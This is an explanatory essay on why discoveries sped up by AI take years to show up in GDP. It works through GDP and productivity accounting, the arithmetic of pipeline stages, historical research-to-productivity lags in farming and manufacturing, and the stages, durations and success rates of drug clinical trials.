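# Why AI-accelerated scientific discoveries take years to show up in GDP

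## What stands between a discovery and GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Over the long run, it rises mainly because people develop better products and better ways to make them, and much of this happens through research. Artificial intelligence (AI) now speeds up parts of that research, but a new drug molecule or battery material adds very little to GDP on the day a laboratory announces it. Someone must first show that it works, build the capacity to make it in quantity, and get people to use it. The time between a discovery and a later event, such as regulatory approval, is called a lag. The lag to first sale is longer than the lag to approval, and the lag to a rise in output that statisticians can detect is longer still.

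Some economists leave science out of their ten-year forecasts of AI's effect on output. Daron Acemoglu does so in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), as he thinks large-scale scientific advances from AI are unlikely within that period. Some AI developers expect decades of progress in biology within a few years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten.

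### What GDP and productivity measure

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Glossary* describes more than one way to calculate GDP. Statisticians can take the value of everything that private industry and government produce and subtract the goods and services used up in production, which leaves "value added". Or they can add up spending: personal consumption, private investment, net exports, and government consumption and investment. The subtraction in the first method prevents double counting. If a drug company buys $20 million of chemicals and sells $100 million of pills, it contributes $80 million, and the chemicals are counted only once, through the firms that made them. When a promising molecule is still just an entry in a database, GDP includes only the spending on the research, which the accounts treat as investment, because patients can't buy the drug yet.

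Headline growth figures refer to real GDP, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis adjusts for inflation. If spending rises by 5 percent in a year and prices rise by 3 percent, real GDP grows by roughly 2 percent.

Labour productivity is real output per hour of work. It goes up when an inventor finds a better process, but it also goes up when a firm simply buys its workers more machines, and economists use a second measure to separate the two. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, derives it from a model by the economist Robert Solow, in which output Q depends on capital K, labour L and a technology term A:

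Q = A × f(K, L)

growth of A ≈ growth of Q − (capital's share × growth of K) − (labour's share × growth of L)

The shares are the fractions of income that go to capital and to labour. Suppose output and capital each grow by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and capital receives 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent. TFP growth is then 3 − (0.4 × 3) − (0.6 × 1) = 1.2 percent. Labour productivity grows by 2 percent, of which 1.2 points come from TFP and 0.8 from the increase in capital per hour worked.

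A new factory can raise GDP without raising total factor productivity (TFP) if it only adds capital of a familiar kind. TFP reflects science only indirectly, because it is the part of output growth that remains after accounting for growth in inputs such as labor and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists its sources as including technological change, economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources between firms. Over a century and a half, though, new methods dominate. In *AI in Research & Development*, a 2026 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the economist Benjamin Jones put real US income per person at 18 to 20 times its 1870 level, a rise of about 2 percent a year. He gave the example of the trip from Illinois to California, which took five or six months by covered wagon and now takes less than five hours by jet, an improvement that more wagons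 could not have produced.

### The chain from discovery to recorded output

Jones compares research to a walk down a corridor of closed doors, most of which open onto broom closets. AI is good at labelling the doors. GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, learned from the known stable materials and then proposed about ten times as many new ones. But a label on a door, Jones warns, is "often the beginning and not the end of a research process", and the research process is itself only the first part of the route to GDP. The whole route has five links:

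1. **Discovery.** Researchers identify a molecule, material or method that looks useful.
2. **Proof that it works.** Trials, tests and regulators establish that it does the job safely and reliably outside the laboratory.
3. **Production capacity.** A firm designs a process, builds or converts a plant, and brings the plant up to its planned volume and quality.
4. **Adoption.** Doctors prescribe the drug, or engineers redesign a product around the material, and use spreads from the first buyers to the rest.
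5. **Recorded output.** Sales enter the national accounts, and statisticians separate the change in quantity and quality from the change in price.

The second link is often the longest, and it involves several steps. Jones describes them for a cancer drug in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). Researchers start with the mutation that drives the tumour and the structure and function of the protein involved. Chemists then look for a compound that disrupts the process strongly enough with few side effects, and they test it in cells, in animals and finally in people. An AI system that predicts the protein's shape completes an early step.

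Whether one stage must wait for another depends mostly on whether it needs information from that stage. A human trial cannot begin until there is a molecule to test, and a large confirmatory trial needs the dose established by a smaller one. These waits are hard to shorten by spending more, and so is the time that biological processes take. Amodei, though optimistic, notes that cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human experiments years, or even decades when the outcome of interest is long-term.

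Other stages run in sequence only because nobody wants to pay for the second before the first has succeeded. A drug company can start building a factory while the last trial is still running. It gains a year or two if the drug works, but loses much or all of the factory's value if the drug fails. Adoption also overlaps with production, since the first customers buy before the plant reaches full volume. The stages don't always run in order, either. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model research as a line from question to idea to design to test, but add that real projects often backtrack. A failed test can send a team back to the question.

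Separate projects can also run in parallel, which makes the eventual rise in output larger but does not make it start sooner. If a hundred laboratories work on a hundred drugs at once, instead of ten laboratories on ten drugs, far more drugs may reach patients in year 15, but none need arrive earlier. The rise starts sooner only if the sequence of steps within each project gets shorter. Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology do not depend on one another, so many could proceed in parallel, but each still needs a minimum number of experiments in sequence.

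### Why one faster stage shortens the whole by so little

A hypothetical product might take four years to discover, eight to prove, three to build capacity for, and five to be adopted widely enough to matter for output, a total of 20 years from the start of research.

| Change | Discovery | Proof | Capacity | Adoption | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 20 | – |
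| Discovery takes half the time | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 18 | 10% |
| Discovery takes no time at all | 0 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 20% |
| Proof takes half the time | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 20% |
| Building starts two years before proof is complete | 4 | 8 | 3, of which 2 overlap | 5 | 18 | 10% |
| Every stage takes half the time | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 50% |

If a stage takes up a share s of the total time and becomes k times faster, the total time falls to (1 − s + s/k) of what it was. Discovery is a fifth of the total here, so even instant discovery would leave 80 percent of the wait. Computer engineers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate the most a program can speed up when only part of it runs faster.

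Overlapping the stages changes which ones delay the launch. In the fifth row, a firm willing to risk its money by starting construction early saves as much time as an AI that halves discovery. If the firm started building three years early, the plant would be ready on the day the proof came in. Faster construction would then save no time, because the launch date would depend only on the trial.

A real case has similar proportions. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites a company that worked on pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, and reported reaching a preclinical candidate (a compound ready for the last tests before human trials) in 18 months instead of at least five or six years. That is roughly 70 percent less time for one stage. If that stage were followed by the hypothetical product's 16 later years, the total would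 fall from about 21.5 years to 17.5, or by 19 percent.

When one stage speeds up, work also piles up in front of the next. For *AI in Science* (2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a good deal of time spent checking AI output. These are scientists' own estimates, and hours saved are not the same as finished discoveries, but the backlog is what one would expect if AI had sped up generating ideas more than testing them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise predicts, on economic grounds, that as the cost of a new hypothesis approaches zero, the cost of a physical test will probably stay the same unless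 someone invests heavily in laboratories.

How much this matters varies by field. *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Anthropic's economists and their co-authors, presents scenarios for how far AI could accelerate research in different disciplines. According to EconoTimes, in *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics if AI did all the work that needs no physical activity, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. In the formula above, these ceilings correspond to physical work taking up about 7 percent of the time in computer science and statistics, and between a quarter and a third in chemistry and biology. Even a threefold rise in biology's research output would be extraordinary, but most of the work of proving the discoveries, building factories and getting the results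 adopted would still lie ahead.

This arithmetic doesn't settle how long the lags will be, because it assumes that AI speeds up only one stage. The last row of the table shows what happens if AI speeds up more than one. Shortening one stage also makes it more valuable to shorten another. Once discovery has fallen from four years to one, proof accounts for 8 of the remaining 17 years, so halving it saves nearly a quarter of the total.

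### Levels, growth rates and the ten-year window

Forecasts of AI's effect usually come as annual growth rates, and small differences between rates compound into large differences in output. An economy that grows at a rate g for n years becomes (1 + g)ⁿ times its original size. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. At the customary 2 percent a year, output is 35 percent higher after 15 years. Doubling output in that time requires growth of about 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent.

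The longer the lag, the faster the economy must grow afterward to double within those 15 years. If growth stays at 2 percent a year for the first five years, it must average 6.1 percent a year for the next ten. If it stays at 2 percent for the first ten, it must average 10.4 percent a year for the last five.

A gain in output can be a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its earlier rate, or a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Most single innovations have level effects. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) observe that these innovations raise productivity growth while adoption spreads, and that the effect fades once the market is saturated. They make exceptions for general purpose technologies, which are widely used, keep improving and prompt further inventions, and for inventions that improve the research process itself. AI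 Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is more cautious about general purpose technologies, since growth fell back even after electrification and computers. The two views are closer than they look, because a long series of level effects, each arriving as the last one fades, is hard to tell from a growth effect while it continues.

A one-time gain in output is also hard to distinguish from permanently faster growth in the data. Suppose an economy starts at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year. One innovation adds 5 percent to output, phased in evenly over ten years, while another permanently raises the growth rate to 2.5 percent. After ten years, output would be 128 in both cases. After 30 years, it would be 190 in the first case and 210 in the second.

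Shortening the lag would raise the level of GDP, but not its long-run growth rate. If every discovery took 15 years to reach the economy instead of 20, five years' worth of improvements would arrive early. Even if all growth came from such discoveries, this would raise output only once, by about 10 percent, and growth would then return to 2 percent. Growth would stay higher only if researchers kept making more discoveries, or better ones, every year.

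A forecast includes only the gains that arrive before it ends. Suppose that a discovery made today will raise GDP by 10 percent, all of it in year 12, in an economy that otherwise grows by 2 percent a year. If output today is 100, it will be 122 in year 10 with or without the discovery. In year 12 it will be 140 with the discovery and 127 without it. An accurate forecast would show average growth of 2.0 percent over ten years and nearly 2.7 percent over 15. Doubling the gain would not change the ten-year figure, but moving its arrival from year 12 to year 9 would bring all of it into the ten-year forecast. A discovery made three years before the forecast began, with the same 12-year lag, would also count in full because its gain would arrive in year 9.

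A forecast's starting date matters as much as the number of years it covers. Acemoglu published his ten-year forecast in 2024. Amodei's five to ten years begin only when what he calls powerful AI exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026. His prediction is about progress in biology and medicine and gives no figure for economic output. A wave of cures that first reached patients in 2035 would fit Amodei's prediction but fall outside Acemoglu's window.

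## How long research has taken to raise productivity in the past

Economists can estimate the whole lag from research to productivity without timing each stage. They compare how much research an industry or country did each year with its productivity in later years. Productivity usually barely changes for several years after the research. In US farming, which has some of the longest records, the effect of public research seems to peak about 15 to 25 years after the spending.

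### How economists measure the lag

A single year's research doesn't reach the economy all at once. Some projects pay off in three years and others in 30, and users take up the results gradually. Economists therefore use a distributed lag, in which this year's productivity depends on research in many earlier years, each with its own weight:

productivity in year t = constant + w₀R(t) + w₁R(t−1) + w₂R(t−2) + … + wₙR(t−n) + other influences

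R is research spending, and the weight w₁₀ is the effect of research done ten years earlier. A regression, the standard statistical method for this, finds the weights that best fit the data. *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) describes the expected pattern, in which the weights start near zero while the research is under way, rise to a maximum as users adopt the results, and then fade as newer knowledge replaces the old.

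People often confuse this pattern's first measurable effect, its peak and its average lag. Suppose the weights are zero for five years, climb in a straight line to a peak in year 15, and fall in a straight line to zero in year 45. The average lag, which counts each year in proportion to its weight, is nearly 22 years, later than the peak because the weights fall more slowly than they rise. If research spending rose permanently, productivity would have made about 6 percent of its eventual gain after ten years and a little under half after 20.

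### Farms, factories and federal budgets

The farm estimates come from a study of the 48 contiguous US states, which Alston and his co-authors summarise in *Research Lags Revisited*. It relates agricultural TFP from 1949 to 2002 to federal and state spending since 1890 on research and extension (practical advice to farmers). In the preferred model, the effect of spending rises and falls smoothly over 50 years, following a gamma distribution. It peaks in year 24 and is mostly over by year 35.

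The histories of individual crops fit such a long lag fairly well. Breeders need 5 to 10 years to develop and test a new variety, and farmers often take another 5 to 10 to adopt it widely. Alston and colleagues think benefits typically peak 15 to 25 years after the first spending. Hybrid corn took longer. Donald Jones, a plant breeder in Connecticut, proposed a practical way to produce the seed in 1918, but farmers began planting it only in the early 1930s, starting in Iowa. New varieties also descend from old ones. Pioneer 2375, a popular wheat released in 1989, has 133 documented entries in its pedigree, 31 of them from before 1920.

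More recent work on farming has found similar lags. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, compared the main lag models on long-run US data and again preferred a 50-year gamma distribution. *Agricultural R&D Lags from a Dual Perspective* repeated part of the state-level analysis with a different method and found a very similar lag. But all of this work covers one sector in one country, and farming has to deal with growing seasons, local soils and evolving pests.

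Academic science has been slow to raise productivity in manufacturing. In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, Adams (1990) measured the accumulated science in academic papers and tested how well it explained productivity in manufacturing industries. He found that research affected productivity in the industry that absorbed it roughly 20 years after it appeared in the academic community. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology, which is closer to practical use, and about 30 years for science that reached an industry by way of other industries.

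A correlation between past research and present productivity could mislead if governments fund more research when they already expect faster growth, or cut funding in recessions. To address this problem, Fieldhouse and Mertens examined 257 large changes in the research budgets of five US agencies between 1947 and 2019 in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, updated December 2025). They used budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to establish the motive for each change, and discarded 46 that responded to short-run economic conditions, such as stimulus packages. They then ran a separate regression of business-sector TFP on the remaining changes for each quarter up to 15 years ahead, so they didn't have to choose the shape of the lag in advance, as the farm studies did.

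After an increase in non-defence research budgets, total factor productivity (TFP) showed no significant change for several years and then rose slowly. By year 15 it was about 0.2 percent higher, for a budget increase large enough to raise the government's stock of research capital by 1 percent at its peak. The rise was statistically clear from about year 8. Real GDP followed a similar path. The estimates cover only 15 years, so they show when the effect first became measurable but can't reliably establish when it peaks or the average lag. TFP showed no lasting rise within 15 years of an increase in defence research budgets, possibly because secrecy slows the spread of that research.

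Much of the delay comes before the research. Agencies' research spending hardly changed for the first year and a half after the budget decision and peaked after about six years. The number of researchers rose in years 3 to 8, and the number of valuable patents rose in years 7 to 13. Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite a 2025 study by Antolin-Diaz and Surico, who started from changes in research spending instead of budget decisions and also found that TFP rose gradually.

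These lags start and end at different events, so their lengths are not directly comparable:

| Study | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Academic science appears | It affects productivity in manufacturing | About 20 |
| Alston and colleagues | Government pays for farm research | Effect on farm productivity peaks | 24 |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | A change in research budgets takes effect | Rise in business-sector TFP is statistically clear | About 8 |

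People ask about an AI-generated discovery's effect on GDP once the discovery exists, so the delay is measured from a later point than in the two studies of government funding. Adams's starting point is the closest match.

### Why the weights are hard to pin down

Research spending changes smoothly from year to year, which makes it hard to tell which year's research raised productivity. If spending grew by exactly 3 percent a year, spending 25 years ago would always be 55 percent of spending five years ago. A model that credited only the older year, with a weight 1.8 times as large, would fit exactly as well as one that credited only the later year. Real budgets grow less steadily than this, but often not by much.

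Economists usually respond by assuming a shape for the weights and estimating only its peak and length. Zvi Griliches, a pioneer of this research, advised his colleagues in 1979 to rely on prior knowledge and "not to expect the data to answer such fine questions". The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The state-level farm study puts the peak at year 24 when its model uses logarithms, but at year 13 when it uses plain amounts. The logarithmic version is the study's preferred one because it fits the data better, but an 11-year difference from one modelling choice is a good reason not to treat 24 as a precise figure.

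Studies of industrial research commonly assume that research, like a machine, is most productive when new and then wears out, often at 15 percent a year. Under that assumption, less than half of its effect remains after five years and less than a fifth after ten. The average lag is under six years, but only because the model leaves no time for development or adoption. *Slow Magic* (Alston, Pardey and colleagues, 2023) argues that this assumption is wrong for industry as well as for farming. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) makes a related objection to a well-known estimate of falling research productivity, which compares each year's productivity growth with the number of researchers that year.

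Research probably doesn't raise productivity immediately, but a company improving its own product need not wait 50 years for the effect. The economist Jean-Paul Chavas told the University of Wisconsin–Madison's agriculture college that private agricultural research has its strongest effect after 5 to 10 years, while public research has its major effect after 15 to 25. Companies choose projects closer to sale, so their lags should be shorter.

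Spillovers, the benefits that research brings to people who did not pay for it, add to the difficulty. In the state-level farm study, each dollar of a state's research brought an average of $21 in benefits to that state and $32 to the country as a whole. A regression that left out other states' research could mistakenly attribute the gains from that research to local research. Adams found a 30-year lag for science that passes through other industries, which suggests that some spillovers arrive too late to appear in a 15-year study of one firm or industry.

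### From scientific papers to patents

Patents often cite the scientific papers behind an invention, so the time between a paper's publication and its citation in a patent application measures one part of the lag from research to productivity. For work funded by the European Research Council, a public funder of basic science, that time averaged 3.7 years, according to Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023). The figure comes from 6,671 projects that won funding between 2007 and 2016, only 40 percent of which had been cited in a patent application. It almost certainly understates the full lag, because a 2007 project had at most about 15 years to be cited and a 2016 project had far fewer.

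Other figures describe the most common lag instead of the average. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) used citations to scientific papers to track how ideas move between universities and firms, and found that the most common lag was about three years. Between firms, it was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. When a few citations come decades later, the average lag is longer than the most common one.

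The measured lag also depends on where in a patent researchers look for citations. Lawyers carefully review the citations on the front page because they help define the patent's legal scope, while inventors tend to supply those in the body text. Marx and Fuegi (2020), in *Understanding the Scientific Heritage of Innovation*, extracted 13.1 million citations from the text of US patents granted since 1836. Fewer than one in eight scientific citations appeared in both places, and those in the text went further back in time. Lags calculated from front pages alone therefore tend to be too short.

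Many inventions draw on science indirectly, by building on an earlier patent that cites a paper. In 2017, Ahmadpoor and Jones measured how far patents are from science by counting the citation steps between patents and papers. Marx and Fuegi repeated the analysis with citations from the text of patents as well as their front pages. They found that patents were about 40 percent closer to science than the original figures implied, although the papers cited in the text are often older.

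Even if the true average time from paper to patent were twice the European figure, it would be about seven and a half years, well short of Adams's 20. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different periods and fields, but it suggests that much of the lag comes after the invention.

### Whether AI-driven research should follow the same timetable

Past estimates are based on research by people, and they include some delays that have little to do with testing or production. An industry has to find a relevant result among thousands of papers and work out how to use it, and AI can already help with both. Governments take years to turn budgets into research, and new scientists take years to train. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the number of new doctorates in science and engineering rose only seven or eight years after an increase in government research funding. A laboratory that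 can run more AI systems does not have to wait for more scientists to graduate.

Lags have also shortened before. In Mexico, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug grew two generations of wheat a year instead of one by moving seed between an irrigated coastal site and the cool highlands. This "shuttle breeding" cut the time to develop and release a variety from about ten years to about five. US farmers also began to replace their wheat varieties sooner. The average age of the varieties they grew fell from nearly 33 years in the 1920s to 13 in the 1960s. Estimates of very long lags are slow to reflect such changes. If a study tracks the effects of research for 50 years and its data end in 2002, it covers the full effect only of research done before about 1952.

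Much of the historical lag comes from work that is needed however good the idea is. Borlaug still had to grow every generation of wheat, and farmers still had to try the new varieties on their own land. Discoveries also build on one another, as the pedigree of Pioneer 2375 shows, and sometimes researchers learn what to try next only after people have used the previous version. The roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates from experience, not measurement, that it takes 10 to 20 years to get from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, and longer if there are many false starts or one very hard step. AI might well shorten this stage.

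It is therefore better to estimate which parts of the old lag AI removes than to apply a 20-year lag unchanged to AI's discoveries or assume that the whole lag will shrink as fast as the research does. For the typical crop variety, research and development take 5 to 10 of the 15 to 25 years before benefits peak. Even if AI eliminated that phase, including field trials, benefits would still take 10 to 15 years to peak unless farmers also adopted the variety faster.

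## The stages of clinical trials and how long each takes

Companies must test new drugs in a fixed order, so the time from discovery to approval is easier to measure than it is for most products. The median time from the start of Phase I, the first human trials, to approval was ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health-care data. IQVIA counts each combination of a drug and a disease separately (Roland, *Global Trends in R&D 2025*, 2025). The ten years exclude the laboratory work before human trials and the time doctors take to adopt the drug after approval.

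### From target to pharmacy

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule that researchers believe contributes to a disease. One example is lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. People with high levels of Lp(a) have more heart attacks. Novartis spent years testing pelacarsen, a drug that reduces the liver's production of it.

Before anyone takes a new drug, researchers study it in cells, laboratory-grown tissue and animals to see whether it acts on its target and at what dose it becomes toxic. In the United States, the company then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin human trials after 30 days unless the agency objects.

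*Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes the traditional scheme, in which Phase I tests safety by giving gradually rising doses to a small number of people, generally healthy volunteers. In Phase II, patients with the disease take the drug, and researchers look for the right dose and the first evidence that it works. In pelacarsen's Phase II trial of 286 patients, the drug lowered Lp(a) by up to 80 percent, according to HCPLive (2026).

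Phase III tests the chosen dose in many more patients, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. Pelacarsen's Phase III trial, Lp(a)HORIZON, had more than 8,300 patients in 42 countries. The drug lowered Lp(a), as it had in Phase II, and the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports an average fall of 78 percent. But Novartis (2026) announced in September that the drug did not significantly reduce the combined risk of cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke and urgent surgery to reopen blocked heart arteries.

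*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates averages for each stage from data for 2000 to 2018. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives newer pass rates, for 2014 to 2023, from the data company Citeline.

| Stage | People per trial | Length (months) | Months until next stage starts | Pass rate, Sertkaya and colleagues | Pass rate, Chancellor |
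|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical tests | – | 31 | 31 | 68% | – |
| Phase I | 51 | 28 | 17 | 60% | 47% |
| Phase II | 235 | 34 | 27 | 36% | 28% |
| Phase III | 630 | 38 | 26 | 66% | 55% |
| Regulatory review | – | 16 | 16 | 88% | 92% |

For review, the fourth column shows the months until approval. Companies often run more than one trial per phase, with an average of two in Phase I, two in Phase II and three in Phase III. The averages also cover diseases with very different trial lengths. Phase III takes 33 months for drugs against infections and 58 for cancer drugs.

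The fourth column adds up to 117 months, or nearly ten years, from the start of preclinical tests to approval. From the start of Phase I, it takes 86 months, or 7.2 years, which is almost three years less than IQVIA's median. Much of the difference may come from overlaps. Sertkaya and colleagues have each phase start before the previous one ends, by the same proportion in every disease area. Phase II, for example, always begins 60 percent of the way through Phase I. The uniform proportion looks more like a single assumption than a measurement. Without overlaps, the three phases and the review would take 116 months, or 9.7 years, which is close to IQVIA's figure.

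Other estimates mostly fall in between. *Timelines of translational science* found a median of eight years from the start of trials to first approval, and a range of 4 to 20. For rare-disease drugs approved between 2020 and 2023, *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* gives 7.2 years, but only up to the application for approval. IQVIA's own figure depends on the starting point. *Evolution of drug development* (Aitken, 2024) counts from the first patent filing or human trial to US launch, and the median for that longer period varied between 11 and 16 years over the decade to 2023.

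Regulatory review is now a fairly small part of the total time. OpenAI's paper *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) says that FDA review has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. The table's 16-month average covers earlier years and varies by type of drug, from under 10 months for cancer drugs to nearly 32 for pain drugs and anaesthetics.

Approval in one country does not put a drug on sale everywhere. EFPIA (2026), the European drug industry's federation, found that Europe had approved 77 percent of the drugs the FDA approved in 2021, but 38 percent of those it approved in 2025. Part of that drop is probably because companies have had four more years to bring the 2021 drugs to Europe.

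### Where the ten years go

A single trial has four parts:

length of trial = set-up + enrolment + treatment and follow-up of the last patient + analysis

During set-up, the company writes the trial's rules, chooses hospitals, signs contracts with them, obtains ethical approval and ships the drug. Patients then enrol gradually, so the first may finish treatment before the last has started. If enrolment takes 16 months and each patient needs 12 months of treatment, the last patient finishes in month 28. Recruiting twice as fast would bring that forward to month 20, but it can't fall below month 12 unless the company changes the treatment or what the trial measures. After the last visit, staff track down missing records and check the data before they compare the groups.

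Between trials, a company has to study the results, decide whether to continue, find the money, design the next trial and make enough of the drug for it. These gaps added 32 months to a typical development programme in 2022, when the pandemic was still causing delays, and 17 months in 2024, according to Roland. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps grew by three months in 2025.

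Enrolment also took longer, rising from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive. The same article gives the total time from Phase I to approval as 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. These single-year changes are somewhat uncertain, because IQVIA's previous annual report put the 2024 total at 9.3 years and enrolment at 15.9 months. Still, both sources put the total at about nine to ten years, with no clear sign that it is falling.

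Enrolment and gaps together seem to take more than half of the ten years. Three successive trials with about 16 months of enrolment each account for four years, gaps add about 20 months, and FDA review takes about ten months. That leaves around three and a half years for set-up, following the last patients, and analysis. This breakdown is only a rough guide, because the medians for separate parts need not add up to the median for the whole.

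Between 2014–18 and 2019–23, trials got shorter on average, but the gaps between them got longer. Trials shortened even though they became more demanding. According to Aitken, in the decade to 2023 the numbers of participants and eligibility criteria each rose by 32 percent and the number of endpoints by 21 percent, while the number of hospitals and other sites fell by 9 percent. More patients, stricter entry rules and fewer sites should all slow enrolment.

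The cause of slower enrolment was different again in 2025, since trials had slightly fewer participants and eligibility criteria than the year before. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) attributes this largely to the number of cancer trials, which recruit more slowly than others. A third of the cancer trials that started in 2025 tested newer kinds of treatment, such as cell therapies and radioactive drugs, which often need specialised hospitals and narrowly defined groups of patients.

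Enrolment in cancer trials got a little faster that year, but the overall figure rose because cancer trials made up more of the total. Suppose cancer trials take 24 months to enrol and others take 12. If cancer makes up 30 percent of trials, the average is 15.6 months. If its share rises to 40 percent while its enrolment time falls to 23 months, the average rises to 16.4, even though neither type of trial has become slower.

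### Trials that wait for events

Some trials follow every patient for a fixed period. Others continue until a set number of patients have had the event the drug is meant to prevent, such as a heart attack. The second kind is common when the event is rare, because researchers learn mainly from how the events divide between the treatment and control groups.

The number of events a trial needs depends on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect. For two equal groups, a standard formula is:

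D = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln HR)²

D is the number of events. HR, the hazard ratio, is the event rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5 percent, and the 1.28 gives the trial a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. A trial needs about 840 events if the drug cuts the event rate by a fifth (HR = 0.8), but only about 90 if it cuts the rate by half.

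The length of the trial then depends on how quickly events occur:

T ≈ D ÷ (N × r) + E ÷ 2

T is the time in years from the first enrolment to the last event needed, N the number of patients, r the share who have an event each year, and E the number of years that enrolment takes. The last term accounts for patients joining at a steady pace and so missing, on average, half the enrolment period. The formula ignores dropouts and applies only if enrolment finishes before the trial does.

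Pelacarsen's trial was to continue until 993 events had occurred and every patient had spent at least two and a half years in it, and its planners expected this to take about six years, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. A hypothetical trial of similar size that needs 1,000 events would take the following times:

| Trial | Patients | Years of enrolment | Patients with an event each year | Length (years) |
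|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8,000 | 2 | 2.5% | 6.0 |
| Enrolment twice as fast | 8,000 | 1 | 2.5% | 5.5 |
| Fewer events than expected | 8,000 | 2 | 2.0% | 7.25 |
| Twice the patients, same enrolment speed | 16,000 | 4 | 2.5% | 4.5 |
| Twice the patients, twice the enrolment speed | 16,000 | 2 | 2.5% | 3.5 |

Faster enrolment saves much more time when the company uses it to recruit additional patients. Doubling the speed saves six months in a trial with 8,000 patients. If the company recruits 16,000 instead, the extra patients save a year and a half by themselves, and doubling the speed saves another year.

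Lp(a)HORIZON resembled the third row. TipRanks' *Ionis ‘remains confident in pelacarsen’ after Novartis update on Phase 3 timing* reports that Novartis postponed the expected results to the first half of 2026 because of the pace at which events were occurring. The trial took seven years. Its patients were also receiving standard treatment for cholesterol and blood pressure. Good existing treatment lowers the event rate, so medical progress can lengthen the next drug's trial. Amgen and Eli Lilly are testing rival Lp(a) drugs in similar trials, which have no set end date, according to Euronext.

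A much better drug would greatly shorten some of these trials. If a drug prevented every heart attack, the first six heart attacks in its trial would all occur in the placebo group. The chance of that happening with a drug that did nothing is 1 in 64, so six heart attacks would be fairly convincing evidence that the drug worked. In the 8,000-patient trial, the sixth would occur about six months after enrolment began. The company would still need to follow patients for longer to check for side effects and see whether the benefit lasted.

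Even a perfect drug for a slow disease would take years to test. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people have the earliest signs of a brain disease that never causes symptoms in its first five years. After that, 10 percent of untreated people develop symptoms each year. Half the participants take a drug that stops the disease completely. The two groups look the same for five years. Then the 500 untreated people produce 50 cases a year, and the sixth case appears after about six weeks. A trial with 100,000 people would eliminate almost all of those six weeks but would still have to run for the first five years.

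Most diseases lie between these two cases. Earlier modelling suggested that a large reduction in Lp(a), sustained for five years, might prevent a fifth of cardiovascular events, according to epocrates. A one-year trial might have missed a real benefit of that kind, because some of the damage that leads to a heart attack happens long before treatment starts.

### How many candidates one approval takes

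Most drugs that enter trials never reach patients. Multiplying Chancellor's pass rates gives the chance that a drug entering Phase I will win approval:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, or 6.7 percent

About 15 candidates therefore enter Phase I for each one approved. Roughly seven of them reach Phase II and two reach Phase III. The pass rates from Sertkaya and colleagues give a higher combined rate of 12.5 percent, or eight candidates per approval. The combined rate also varies from year to year. In IQVIA's data, which Aitken presents, it was 24.5 percent in 2015, 5.9 percent in 2022 and 10.8 percent in 2023.

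The chance of approval has fallen over time. Earlier editions of the analysis that Chancellor updated put it at 10.4 percent in 2014, 9.6 percent in 2016 and 7.9 percent in 2021. The largest change came in Phase I, where the pass rate fell from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent in 2021–23. Companies now often include patients in Phase I and look for early signs that the drug works, which lets them drop weak candidates before the expensive trials. This can't be the whole explanation, because dropping weak candidates early should have raised pass rates in Phases II and III, and those fell too.

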